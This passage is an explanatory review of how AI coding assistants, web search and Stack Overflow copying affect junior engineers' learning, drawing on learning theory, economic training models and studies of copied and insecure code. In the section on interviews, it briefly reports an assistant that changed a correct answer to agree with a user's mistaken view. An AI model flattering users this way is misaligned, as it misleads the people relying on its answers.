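# AI coding assistants, Stack Overflow and how junior engineers learn

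## Copied answers, web search and AI assistants

AI coding assistants write, explain or correct program code. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, much of it code. Before these tools began to spread in about 2023, a programmer with a problem usually typed it into a search engine and ended up on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues, 2024) puts the time spent seeking and using information at about 32% of the working day.

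Looking up answers was also part of the training for early-career engineers, meaning people in roughly their first two years of paid software work, including interns. Many of them now ask an assistant first. A study can show whether this helps them finish sooner without showing whether they learn more or less, and vice versa.

### One error, three routes

An engineer a few months into a first job might need to load a file of business records into pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The command `pd.read_csv('data/businesses.csv')` fails with a `UnicodeDecodeError` the engineer has never seen before. The message includes "'utf-8' codec can't decode byte 0xd1". The command and error come from DS100's *File Encoding*, part of a data science textbook.

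A file is a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and an encoding is the rule for turning those numbers into characters. Pandas assumes the encoding is UTF-8 unless the programmer specifies another. This file uses an older encoding, ISO-8859-1, also called Latin-1. The byte 0xd1 is the letter Ñ in Latin-1, but in UTF-8 it begins a two-byte character, and the next byte must fall within a certain range. The next byte in this file doesn't, so pandas stops with an error. The tutorial site bobbyhadz explains that text should be decoded with the same encoding that produced it. Adding the argument `encoding='ISO-8859-1'` fixes the error.

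Suppose the engineer searches for the error and reads a Stack Overflow page about it carefully. The top answer gives the extra argument. A comment underneath warns that Latin-1 has a character for every possible byte, so Python will never raise this error with it, even when Latin-1 is the wrong encoding for the file. Another answer shows how to guess a file's encoding first. The engineer tries that and, like the textbook, gets ISO-8859-1 with a confidence of only 0.73, compared with 1.0 for the other files. So the engineer opens the table and checks that the names look right. The whole process takes perhaps twenty minutes.

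The engineer might instead open the same page, copy the line from the top answer, change the file name and move on within a minute.

The engineer can also paste the error into an assistant, which will return the corrected line, probably with a paragraph on encodings. The engineer can then read the paragraph and ask why that byte was invalid, or copy the line without reading it.

Every route ends in the same working code. A month later a second file arrives, this one really in UTF-8, and the engineer reuses the old line. The code raises no error, but a customer named José appears in the table as JosÃ©. An engineer who has learned what an encoding is will know where to look, while one who learned only that the extra argument makes the error go away may not connect the garbled name with the earlier fix.

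### How Stack Overflow works

Joel Spolsky, who founded Stack Overflow with Jeff Atwood, described its design on opening day in the Joel on Software post *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008). Each question was meant to resemble a Wikipedia article on a single, very narrow problem and to appear on the site only once. Users propose answers, and other users vote them up or down. Votes earn the author reputation points, and users with enough points gain further rights, such as editing other people's posts.

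Stack Overflow lists answers by score, not date, so a conversation held through answers soon falls out of order. Spolsky intended this, because he wanted askers to add missing facts to the question and answerers to then revise their answers, so that the next reader would find one clean question with one clean solution. The founders also saw editing as the remedy for old or insecure code, which on earlier forums stayed at the top of search results for years.

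The asker can mark one answer as accepted. Stack Overflow pinned that answer above all the others, whatever its score, until September 2021, according to a staff announcement on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion forum for Stack Overflow and its sister sites. One user argued that the asker is the person least qualified to pick the best answer. Another replied that the asker at least has a reason to run the code, while people without the problem will vote for anything that looks convincing. Both described real weaknesses. A high score is evidence that many programmers found an answer useful or plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the answer suits the reader's own code.

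Much of the correction on Stack Overflow happens in the comments beneath questions and answers. Votes are anonymous, so an author who loses points cannot learn why. Stepanenko, in advice to users of the site, therefore urges people who spot a wrong answer to explain why in a comment. Users also close questions that are too similar to earlier ones. A guide from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, tells people to search before asking, since they will usually find a closely related question and can adapt its solution.

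Adapting an answer matters for learning because readers of Stack Overflow are nearly always looking at somebody else's problem and must work out how it differs from their own. People who post a question have to describe the error, cut the code down to the relevant part and list what they have tried, and sometimes that work alone exposes the fault. The page also shows rival solutions, objections, dates and the asker's circumstances, but readers can ignore all of these. In *Rift Between Junior and Senior Developers*, the software engineer Trisha Gee (2024) recalls juniors who pasted in lines from the site without knowing which of them did anything, and says her own generation did much the same with the search engine AltaVista. Her essay rests on experience and contains no counts, but it is a useful warning against comparing AI with an imagined past in which everyone read the comments.

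### AI coding assistants in late 2026

Assistants come in a few forms. Autocomplete suggests the rest of a line or function as the engineer types, and the engineer can accept it with one keystroke. A chat assistant answers questions. A coding agent takes a goal, plans the work, edits files, runs the program, reads the resulting errors and tries again, with little human input. Al Haque and colleagues found mostly the first two in use in 2024. Of their 128 survey respondents, 118 used ChatGPT and 62 used GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool.

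The assistant's form affects what the engineer sees. Autocomplete might fill in the `encoding` argument before any error occurs. To use chat, the engineer has to notice the error message and copy it. An agent can run into the error, fix it and report that the file has loaded without the engineer knowing that anything went wrong.

Still, people can use the same tool in very different ways. They can delegate, asking for the finished solution, or seek explanations, asking for concepts, reasons or hints while doing the reasoning themselves. A chat assistant works equally well for both, and an engineer can switch between them from one question to the next.

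Nobody else reads the answers in a private chat with an AI assistant. In 17 interviews, Al Haque and colleagues heard that older sources are vetted by a community, while AI answers lack that check. One participant got a correct answer, but the assistant then changed it to agree with the participant's own view. Another got a partial account of a Python library and found the missing steps only in the official documentation. Some checked one assistant's answers against another's. For problems tied to a particular software set-up, participants still went to Stack Overflow, hoping that another developer had had the same problem. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, but chat answers still come without votes or dissenting comments from other readers.

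The improvement is easiest to see in agents. The research organisation METR tracks it using what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under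 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

However, success rates vary by task. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work. Without human intervention, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Agents do worse at work that calls for judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

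These figures suggest that a junior engineer can now give an assistant a whole afternoon's assignment, where a few years ago it would have been a function or an error message, although none of them describes a junior's typical tasks. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested much weaker assistants, usually in a different form.

### What counts as learning

Studies in this field measure at least four things, and they can move in opposite directions.

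Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while help is available. In the encoding example, all the routes earn full marks, though some are faster. Unassisted performance is how well someone does afterwards without help, for example when the engineer has to fix the same kind of error in a plain editor with no browser or assistant. Researchers usually measure learning this way, mostly because they can do it in the same session.

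Retention is what a person still remembers after a delay of days or weeks. It is harder to measure because the researcher has to bring people back, and some don't return. Transfer is using what one learned on a new problem. The garbled José example tests transfer because the symptom has changed and only the underlying idea carries over. Someone who memorised the extra argument could pass a retention test but fail this one.

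A practising engineer might object that tests without help are artificial, because engineers will have the assistant at work. That may well be right for details of syntax. The objection is weaker when an engineer has to judge whether an answer is any good, or has to notice a problem before asking about it, as in the second file, where there was no error message to paste.

### Compared with what?

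A study can only show whether AI harms learning relative to what the people without AI could use, which might be nothing at all, official documentation, web search or Stack Overflow.

An AI assistant's measured effect on learning depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, in an invented example, that engineers solve a problem and later take a test without help. Those who read Stack Overflow carefully average 70 points, those who solved the problem without help average 60, those who used an assistant average 55, and those who pasted the top answer average 45. The assistant users score 15 points lower than the careful readers and 5 lower than those who had no help, but 10 higher than those who pasted.

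Real web-search groups contain both people who read answers carefully and people who just paste them. If a share p reads carefully, the group averages 45 + 25p points. The assistant looks harmful at p = 0.6, where the group averages 60, and helpful at p = 0.2, where it averages 50. The comparison reverses at p = 0.4. So the result depends partly on how often programmers merely copied code from Stack Overflow before AI, which is an empirical question.

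The score of 55 with the assistant is also an average. Half the group could have asked for explanations and scored 68, while the other half delegated the work and scored 42. The average alone doesn't show whether scores differed with how people used the assistant, which is most of what a junior engineer would want to know.

### Random assignment and effect size

If a company's heavy users of AI score lower on a skills test than its light users, the assistant may have held them back, but it is just as possible that they rely on it more because their skills were weaker to begin with. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide who gets the assistant. The groups then differ in ability, motivation and experience only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

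Researchers can randomise who has access to an AI assistant, but the people with access usually choose how to use it. If those who delegate work to it do worse than those who ask it for explanations, differences between the two groups that existed before the study may explain the gap.

Studies use different tests, so a gap of 7 points in one can't be set directly beside a gap of 7 in another. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the typical spread of scores within a group:

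d = (mean 1 − mean 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their group's average. Pooling combines the two groups' standard deviations into one. When the groups are the same size, this means squaring each standard deviation, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

Suppose 25 engineers with web search average 67 on a later test, with a standard deviation of 9, and 25 with an assistant average 60, with a standard deviation of 11. The pooled standard deviation is √((81 + 121) / 2), or about 10.05, so d is 7 / 10.05, or about 0.7. Some papers instead report g, which is d corrected slightly for small samples and comes to 0.69 here.

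If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, d = 0.7 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is because the difference between two such scores averages 0.7 standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations, so it is above zero in about 69% of draws. A d of 0.7 is large for research on teaching, but the engineer from the lower-scoring group still scores higher in nearly a third of the pairings.

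An estimate from 50 people is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.13 to 1.27, or from hardly noticeable to very large.

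## What theories of learning and training predict

Psychologists have found that when practice feels smooth and brings quick improvement, people often retain less than when it feels slow. This gives them reason to distrust quick fixes, whether from Stack Overflow or an AI assistant. But they have also found that people learn nothing from some kinds of struggle. Economists worry that AI could take away the junior work through which engineers are taught.

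### Why effort can help

*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) distinguishes a memory's storage strength, which is how firmly it connects to other things the person knows, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind right now. How well someone performs in the moment depends only on retrieval strength. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) explains that the easier something already is to retrieve, the less storage strength a person gains by studying or recalling it again. An engineer with `encoding='ISO-8859-1'` on the screen has perfect access to it, so the theory predicts that they learn little by typing it and would learn more by trying to recall it three weeks later.

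Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that slow practice but improve retention and transfer. They include spacing out practice, mixing topics and testing oneself instead of rereading. In one experiment that the Bjorks describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised them in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, while those who had practised one formula at a time solved 20%.

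Software work provides some of this without any planning, because bugs turn up in no particular order and a similar one may return after a month. But engineers benefit only if they try to remember the earlier fix before asking for it again.

Two of the best-supported findings concern that attempt. People remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone shows it to them (the generation effect), and they remember material better after recalling it than after rereading it (the retrieval or testing effect). Bjork and Bjork consider it a lost opportunity when learners look up an answer they could have worked out. That applies to Stack Overflow as much as to AI. They also report that a failed attempt can make later study more effective, so spending a few minutes guessing what byte 0xd1 means could help even if the guess is wrong.

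The theory predicts that engineers learn more when they try a problem before asking for help, whichever tool they then use. Careful search still has one advantage, because engineers have to adapt an answer written for somebody else and so produce a small part of the solution themselves. Engineers who paste code or delegate the task mostly skip this step.

These effects are moderate. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites meta-analyses that put the testing effect at 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations and the generation effect at 0.40. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* cites average generation effects of 0.50 when the same people tried both conditions and 0.28 when separate groups each tried one. The generation effect grows with the delay before the test, according to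 *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*, so a quiz given straight after a task may understate it. But much of this research used word pairs or words with missing letters, which are very different from debugging.

*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* applies the idea to AI, arguing that generative AI "systematically removes" desirable difficulties and that its fluent answers leave learners overconfident. The first claim is too strong, since an engineer can attempt a fix before asking the assistant to check it. The claim about overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because people misjudge their learning even without AI. In another experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people who practised keystroke patterns one at a time did well during practice but markedly overestimated how well they would do the next day.

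### When effort is wasted

Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background knowledge to overcome it. Cognitive load theory explains this by the limits of working memory, which holds what people are thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. The load depends on how many items a person must consider together, which Chen and colleagues call element interactivity. Memorising the foreign word for "cat" involves one element. Solving 2x + 5 = 3 involves a dozen or more for a beginner but perhaps one for an expert, who recognises the whole pattern.

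The theory divides the load on working memory into three kinds:

- Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. In the encoding example, it is the relation between bytes, characters and the rule that connects them.
- Extraneous load comes from how the material reaches the learner, such as six open browser tabs, two of them about an old version of Python.
- Germane load is the working memory that the learner actually devotes to the intrinsic part, such as working out why 0xd1 is invalid here.

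Paas and van Merriënboer (2020), in *Cognitive-Load Theory*, describe the aim of instruction as replacing unproductive cognitive load with productive load. By that standard, an hour of fruitless searching is mostly unproductive load, and an assistant that goes straight to the relevant explanation helps the engineer. The engineer can use the freed capacity to understand encodings or to work on the next ticket.

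Research on worked examples, which are problems presented with their solutions, strengthens the case for AI. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which novices learned geometry. The novices learned simple material, the formulas themselves, better by generating answers than by studying them, but they learned to solve problems with the formulas better by studying worked examples. More advanced learners did better by generating answers for both tasks. In another study, people learned to troubleshoot electrical circuits, which is fairly close to debugging. Those who only studied worked examples did as well on an immediate test as those who also solved problems, and better on a delayed one.

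The paper argues for cognitive load theory, and John Sweller, who developed the theory, is one of the review's four authors. Other experiments with similar material found no difference. Even so, the results are enough to reject a rule that juniors should always struggle first.

The kind of example a beginner gets also matters. Raspberry Pi Foundation (2023) guidance for programming teachers separates process-oriented examples, which give the reason for each step, from product-oriented ones, which show one possible solution. Complete novices benefit from the first kind, and people with some experience then benefit more from the second. A one-line fix is product-oriented, whether it comes from Stack Overflow or an assistant. But an engineer can ask the assistant to explain the fix in terms of the file that failed, and can keep asking until the explanation makes sense, whereas a Stack Overflow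 page offers only the explanations people have already written.

Tailoring also has a drawback. An assistant that returns code already fitted to the engineer's file leaves nothing to adapt, and *Reducing Cognitive Load through the Worked Example Effect within a Serious Game* treats adapting examples as a skill that programmers need. These theories predict that a tailored explanation should help a novice more than tailored code does.

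### Handing over the thinking

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. Programmers have always done it, and they don't need to memorise every argument of `read_csv`. The effect on learning depends on which work they hand over. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, suggests tracking planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction separately. Someone who pastes from Stack Overflow offloads generation but usually still has to choose a page and see whether the code runs, whereas a coding agent can do all five.

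*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) calls delegation the substitute mode, because the tool replaces the learner's own practice, and calls asking for explanations, hints and checks the complement mode, because the learner keeps practising. Yao notes that chess computers work as complements because they replace the opponent and leave the player to do the thinking. Delegation can still teach something if the learner reviews and criticises the output.

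### An illustrative model

A toy model puts speed and effort together:

learning = tasks done × share of the reasoning done oneself

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer who searches carefully finishes ten tasks in a week and does all the reasoning. One who pastes from Stack Overflow also finishes ten but does 60% of the reasoning, and one who delegates to AI finishes fifteen and does 40%.

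| Route | Tasks | Share of reasoning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Pasting from Stack Overflow | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Delegating to AI | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Using AI but doing most of the reasoning | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |

Engineers learn less by delegating to AI than by searching carefully, and the same amount as by pasting. At fifteen tasks a week, they learn more with AI than by careful search if they do more than two-thirds (10/15) of the reasoning. A faster tool lowers that threshold, to a quarter at forty tasks a week, although an engineer doing that many tasks may find it hard to do even that much of the reasoning.

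The model's biggest omission is that reasoning takes time. Suppose each of the ten tasks done by careful search takes an hour, half of it reasoning. Fifteen delegated tasks in the same ten hours take 40 minutes each, of which 12 are reasoning (40% of 30 minutes) and 28 are other work. If the engineer does a share s of the reasoning, each task takes 28 + 30s minutes, and learning over the ten hours is 600s / (28 + 30s). This exceeds the 10 from careful search only when s is above 0.93. The AI's advantage nearly vanishes because most of the time it saved was the engineer's reasoning time.

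The model also treats all reasoning as equally useful, whereas cognitive load theory implies that a beginner's unaided reasoning may teach less than a good explanation. It leaves out forgetting, feedback, wrong answers and the difference between fifteen similar tasks and fifteen varied ones, and it assumes that people spend the time they save on more tasks.

### Skill in use and skill in formation

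Testing these predictions requires measuring how much of the reasoning engineers do themselves and what they can do later. Fan argues that the largest datasets on AI use record neither properly. They mostly show people using skills they already have (the "stock") and contain little evidence of how people acquire new ones ("formation"). Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. The labels depend on the subject as well as the person, so a senior engineer learning an unfamiliar library is in formation for that library.

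In Fan's notation, Y is the immediate output, such as working code. K₀ and K₁ are what someone can do unassisted before and after a period of AI use, and learning is the difference:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Usage logs record output (Y) for millions of conversations, but not what users knew before (K₀) or after (K₁). Controlled experiments can measure the change in knowledge (ΔK), but they have at most about a thousand participants, mostly students and other novices. The positive productivity figures and the worrying test scores may both be right, because productivity figures measure output and test scores measure knowledge.

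Fan also distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the thinking learners do themselves. A learner given hints can click through them without thinking, while one given a complete answer can check it line by line. Three studies in the review randomised the kind of help, but none randomised the share of the thinking that learners did themselves, which is the key variable in the toy model.

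The paper proposes linking people's chat records, with their consent, to later tests taken without AI. Fan estimates that such a study would need thousands of participants to detect plausible effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding skills across the population.

### Junior work as payment for training

The predictions so far are for juniors who have a job and change only their tools. Two economic models describe what happens to training when AI takes over junior work. They compare workplaces before and after automation, so they don't directly show whether AI teaches better than Stack Overflow.

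The economist Gary Becker observed that companies underinvest in general skills because a rival can hire the worker once trained. Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms got around this by having juniors do useful work while they learned. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covered the salary and kept the associate around long enough to learn. Garicano expects AI to write Python scripts for data cleaning with minimal oversight, which is the sort of work in which a junior engineer meets an encoding error.

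Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain formally in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a trainee who has no money to pay for teaching and cannot simply promise to pay later, so the trainee works in exchange for it. This gives the senior a reason to stretch the training out. In the model, a trainee who knows less than the AI no longer produces anything of value, while AI may make a fully trained person more productive.

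The effect of AI on careers and training depends on the ratio of a graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio exceeds e, about 2.72, careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below e there is no such guarantee, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the arrangement. In an earlier version, Garicano and Rayo compared the graduate's output using AI with what the AI produces alone. By that definition, if the AI alone produces 100 units and a graduate using it produces 300, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If better models raise these to 200 and 500, the ratio falls to 2.5, below e, even though graduates are more productive than before.

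A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e can come from. Let a graduate produce G a year, and let r be the rate at which people discount future income. A trainee who can already produce x could leave and earn x elsewhere. With training due to end at time T, the trainee stays at time t only if

x(t) ≤ G·e^(−r(T − t))

The senior teaches up to this limit and keeps the trainee's output, which is worth T·G·e^(−rT) at the outset. This value is highest when training lasts T = 1/r, and the trainee's starting skill is then G/e, or 37% of a graduate's. If the AI produces less than this, the training schedule can stay the same. If it produces more, the senior has to bring the trainee up to the AI's level before getting anything back, and has less left to teach in exchange for work. With a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years if a graduate produces more than e (about 2.7) times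 as much as the AI, 6.9 years if a graduate produces twice as much, and 1.8 years if a graduate produces 1.2 times as much.

The prediction weakens if someone else can pay for the training. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs for certified training. A junior might also agree to accept lower pay after training, but that promise would have to be enforceable. Juniors who learn from an AI assistant have less need to work in exchange for a senior's teaching, so this exchange could decline without an equal loss of learning.

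### Junior work as access to experts

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) studies tacit knowledge, the practical judgment that is hard to write down and that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow against future earnings, so they can pay for a good mentor only by accepting lower wages, which cannot fall below zero.

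Each expert's project contains N units of routine work. Machines can do I of them, and novices do the rest, so every expert who produces anything hires N − I novices. That number must be above one. There are then too few novices to go round, and only the more skilled experts hire. Each of them passes their skill on to several people, the least skilled experts drop out, and the next generation is better on average. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

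(N − I)^θ

where θ is higher when exceptional skill is less rare.

Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each active expert trains 1.7 novices, about 59% of experts are active, and output grows by about 30% a generation. If machines take over a little more work, so that I = 1.2, each active expert trains 1.5 novices, about 67% of experts are active, and growth falls to about 22%. Every novice still has a job, so counting junior jobs would not reveal the problem, but some novices now learn from weaker experts who wouldn't have hired anyone before. Output rises at first, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts are at work, but the slower growth can later outweigh that gain.

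The result depends on how much one expert can supervise. If AI lets the best engineers run more projects at once, more juniors may work with them and growth can speed up. New kinds of work that need juniors have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on whether juniors now have different mentors.

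The basic model also assumes that all routine tasks give equal access to the expert's knowledge. If AI mainly takes over tasks that taught juniors nothing, they lose less than the model implies. The model further assumes that juniors learn only from their mentor, though Ide relaxes this in an extension that allows independent innovation. This is a large omission for programmers, because Stack Overflow has long let them learn from experts they never worked with. An AI assistant can spread such written knowledge further, but it can't replace a mentor for knowledge that experts have never put into words.

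## What observation showed about copying from Stack Overflow

Researchers began studying how programmers use code from the web long before AI assistants arrived. They found that programmers copied a lot of code and often made some changes to it. But they nearly always measured the code and rarely measured what the programmer knew afterwards.

### Searching to learn and searching to be reminded

In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Brandt, Guo and colleagues asked 20 Stanford students to build a web chat room in two and a half hours. The students had been programming for 8.3 years on average, but only one had spent more than a year as a professional developer, and 13 rated themselves novices in at least one of the technologies they needed. They could use any resource, including any code on the internet. Three of them downloaded an existing chat room and changed it.

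On average, the students spent 25.5 of 135 minutes on the web, or 19% of their time, over 18 visits. About a third of the code in their projects was pasted from web pages. The researchers sat beside the students, asked why they had opened a page, and identified three purposes from their answers.

| Purpose | Typical search | Time on the web | Code copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar concept | "ajax tutorial" | Tens of minutes | Dozens of lines, tested at once |
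| Clarifying how to do something half-known | "javascript timer" | About a minute | Several lines, often not tested at once |
| Being reminded of a detail | "mysql fetch array" | Under a minute | Varies |

Students who were learning often tried a tutorial's code before reading its text. One copied four lines without knowing what some of them did, deleted two, renamed the variables and ran the result within 90 seconds. Brandt and colleagues argue that such tinkering either produces understanding or shows the programmer which part of the tutorial to read. This is plausible and resembles the generation effect, but they didn't test it.

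Other students got code working without fully understanding it. One got a cryptic error message about XML, a data format, searched for its exact wording, and found a message board that showed the faulty line and the corrected one. The student fixed the bug "without ever fully understanding the cause", much like the engineer who pastes in the encoding argument and moves on.

Another student copied six lines for connecting to a database and told the researchers he had copied them "hundreds of times". He had never learned them because he knew the page would always be there. Bjork and Bjork's theory predicts this outcome, since he never had to recall the lines. But he had also decided they weren't worth remembering, and not knowing them seems to have caused him little trouble.

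Brandt and colleagues examined whether people searched in similar ways outside the laboratory. They used 101,289 searches that 24,293 programmers made in July 2008 on a site about Adobe Flex, a framework for building web applications, and classified a sample of search sessions by hand. Of the 252 sessions they could interpret, 22% appeared to be for learning and 78% for reminders.

If junior engineers' searches divide in the same way, most of those searches teach them very little, and they would not lose much by using an AI assistant instead. But the sample came from only 19 frequent users, and people new to a job presumably have more to learn and less to be reminded of. Counting sessions also understates learning, because sessions spent learning take longer than others. In the laboratory, the longest tenth of visits took up 41% of the time on the web.

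Stack Overflow was brand new at the time, so these results describe web search in general.

### How often visitors copied

For April Fools' Day in 2021, Stack Overflow pretended to charge people for copying from the site. The software behind the joke let the company log every copy command for two weeks. Stack Overflow (2021) counted 40.6 million copies and found that one in four people who visited a question copied something within five minutes. They copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text, and from answers about 35 times as often as from comments.

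Answers that the asker hadn't accepted accounted for 52% of the copies from answers, although accepted answers were copied more often on average, seven times each compared with five. Visitors copied one answer 288 times despite its score of −2. It was apparently a shorter version of the accepted answer above it.

The log recorded neither the copied text nor what people did with it. Someone who copied after four minutes may have read the whole page first, and someone who copied nothing may have understood the idea and written their own code. Comments usually contain little code, so the low figure for them doesn't show that people ignored them. Visitors who had no account or weren't logged in made 86% of the copies, so the data cannot separate juniors from experienced engineers.

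### What happened to the code

In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, for snippets of Java code from Stack Overflow. In a sample of 2,313 popular projects, 9% contained at least one of the 222 snippets they looked for. Stack Overflow's licence requires people to credit the code they reuse, but only 24% of the files with a copy included a link to the site. In a larger search of 64,281 projects, the figure was 7.6%. Baltes and Diehl conclude that programmers credit at most a quarter of what they copy.

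A link to the Stack Overflow page matters for maintenance as well as for the licence. Without one, later maintainers can't easily go back and read the objections or find a corrected version.

The links also let researchers compare the original with the copy. Baltes and Diehl took 100 answers that Java files linked to and found that programmers had adapted the code in 60 cases and left it unchanged in 22. Most of the others involved answers with no code to copy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Developers Utilize Source Code from Stack Overflow?*, examined 321 links in 289 files from larger projects in five languages:

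| What the programmer did | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the code exactly | 66 | 20.5% |
| Changed only names or layout | 32 | 10.0% |
| Changed what the code did | 69 | 21.5% |
| Wrote new code from the idea in the answer | 40 | 12.5% |
| Linked to the page as background, with no reuse | 114 | 35.5% |

This looks much better than blind pasting. But both samples contain only people who credited their source, and people who add a link may also take more care with the code. Baltes and Diehl's wider searches found uncredited copies, but mainly detected code that had hardly changed, so they can't show how often people adapted what they copied.

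In Wu and colleagues' sample of credited copies, programmers changed the behaviour of 69 of the 167 snippets, or 41%. If a quarter of all copies carry a credit, the share for all copies could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the uncredited snippets were changed in this way, to about 85%, if all of them were. With the invented test scores earlier, the comparison between AI and web search reversed at 40% careful readers, which falls within that range, so the evidence from GitHub is compatible with either result. Changing code is also only a loose sign of careful reading, since people can study an answer closely and find that it already fits.

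Wu and colleagues also surveyed 453 developers. Among the 380 who had reused code from question-and-answer sites, 25% said they rewrote such code about once a week, and 15% said they reused it that often. Asked why they would rewrite code, 65% said it had to fit their own program and 44% said they didn't understand the original. Nearly nine in ten respondents had more than five years in software engineering, so juniors may behave differently. Abdalkareem, Shihab and Rilling found in *On code reuse from StackOverflow* that in some teams building Android apps, the least experienced developers reused the most code. They also found a higher percentage of bugs in files after the reuse, though people may look for outside code when the work is already difficult.

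### An experiment with Android developers

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016, that comes closer to showing how Stack Overflow itself affects people's work. They gave 54 participants the same unfinished Android app and assigned them in rotation to use only Stack Overflow, only the official Android documentation, only two books, or any mix of web pages and those books. Most participants were students, and 14 were working or had recently worked as programmers.

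Each participant had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. The researchers didn't ask for secure code because they wanted to see whether participants would think of security themselves. In one task, the app had to connect securely to a server whose certificate, the file that proves a server's identity, had the wrong name. A programmer can handle this one mismatch or make the app accept any certificate. Both fixes remove the error message, but the second lets an attacker pose as the server and read the user's data.

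Participants with Stack Overflow produced working code in 67% of tasks, those with books in 66%, and those with the official documentation in 40%. Acar and colleagues then checked the working solutions for security.

| Allowed source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
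| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |

In the researchers' statistical model, the Stack Overflow group did significantly better than the documentation group at getting code to work, but significantly worse than the documentation and book groups at making it secure. The difference in security between the Stack Overflow group and the group that could choose its own resources could have been due to chance.

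The documentation looks better in percentages than in counts. The documentation group and the Stack Overflow group each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. Compared with the Stack Overflow group, the documentation group less often produced code that worked but was insecure, and more often failed to produce working code at all. The 86% covers only the tasks that people finished using the documentation, which was a difficult source, and those people may have been the stronger programmers.

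Still, a failure is easier to learn from when the code won't run, because the programmer knows that something is missing. A programmer whose app connects to a fake server gets no error, just as the engineer in the encoding example gets none from the second file.

Books led to the most solutions that were both working and secure, 27, although participants rated them the hardest source to use. Professionals got slightly more of the four tasks working than the other participants did, 2.8 on average against 2.1, but the share of their solutions that was secure was almost the same, 69% against 66%.

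Participants who could choose their sources mostly read the official documentation. But as time ran out, they often pasted code from Stack Overflow, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. A junior engineer with a deadline might well do the same at work.

Acar and colleagues also noticed a difference in understanding. Participants with books or documentation could often explain the secure solution correctly, and some sketched it, but they couldn't turn it into working code. Several in the Stack Overflow group had the opposite problem. One scrolled through snippets and said, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." The researchers give no counts for this and didn't test anyone's knowledge. If the pattern is real, a test of concepts might reverse the ranking given by a score for finished code.

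### Insecure snippets in published apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) examined whether such code reaches the public. The researchers collected 4,019 security-related Android snippets from the site, labelled 1,360 of them by hand as secure or insecure, and trained a classifier on those labels to label the full set. In the best of five test runs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 90% of the time. The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google's app store for code with the same logic as the snippets.

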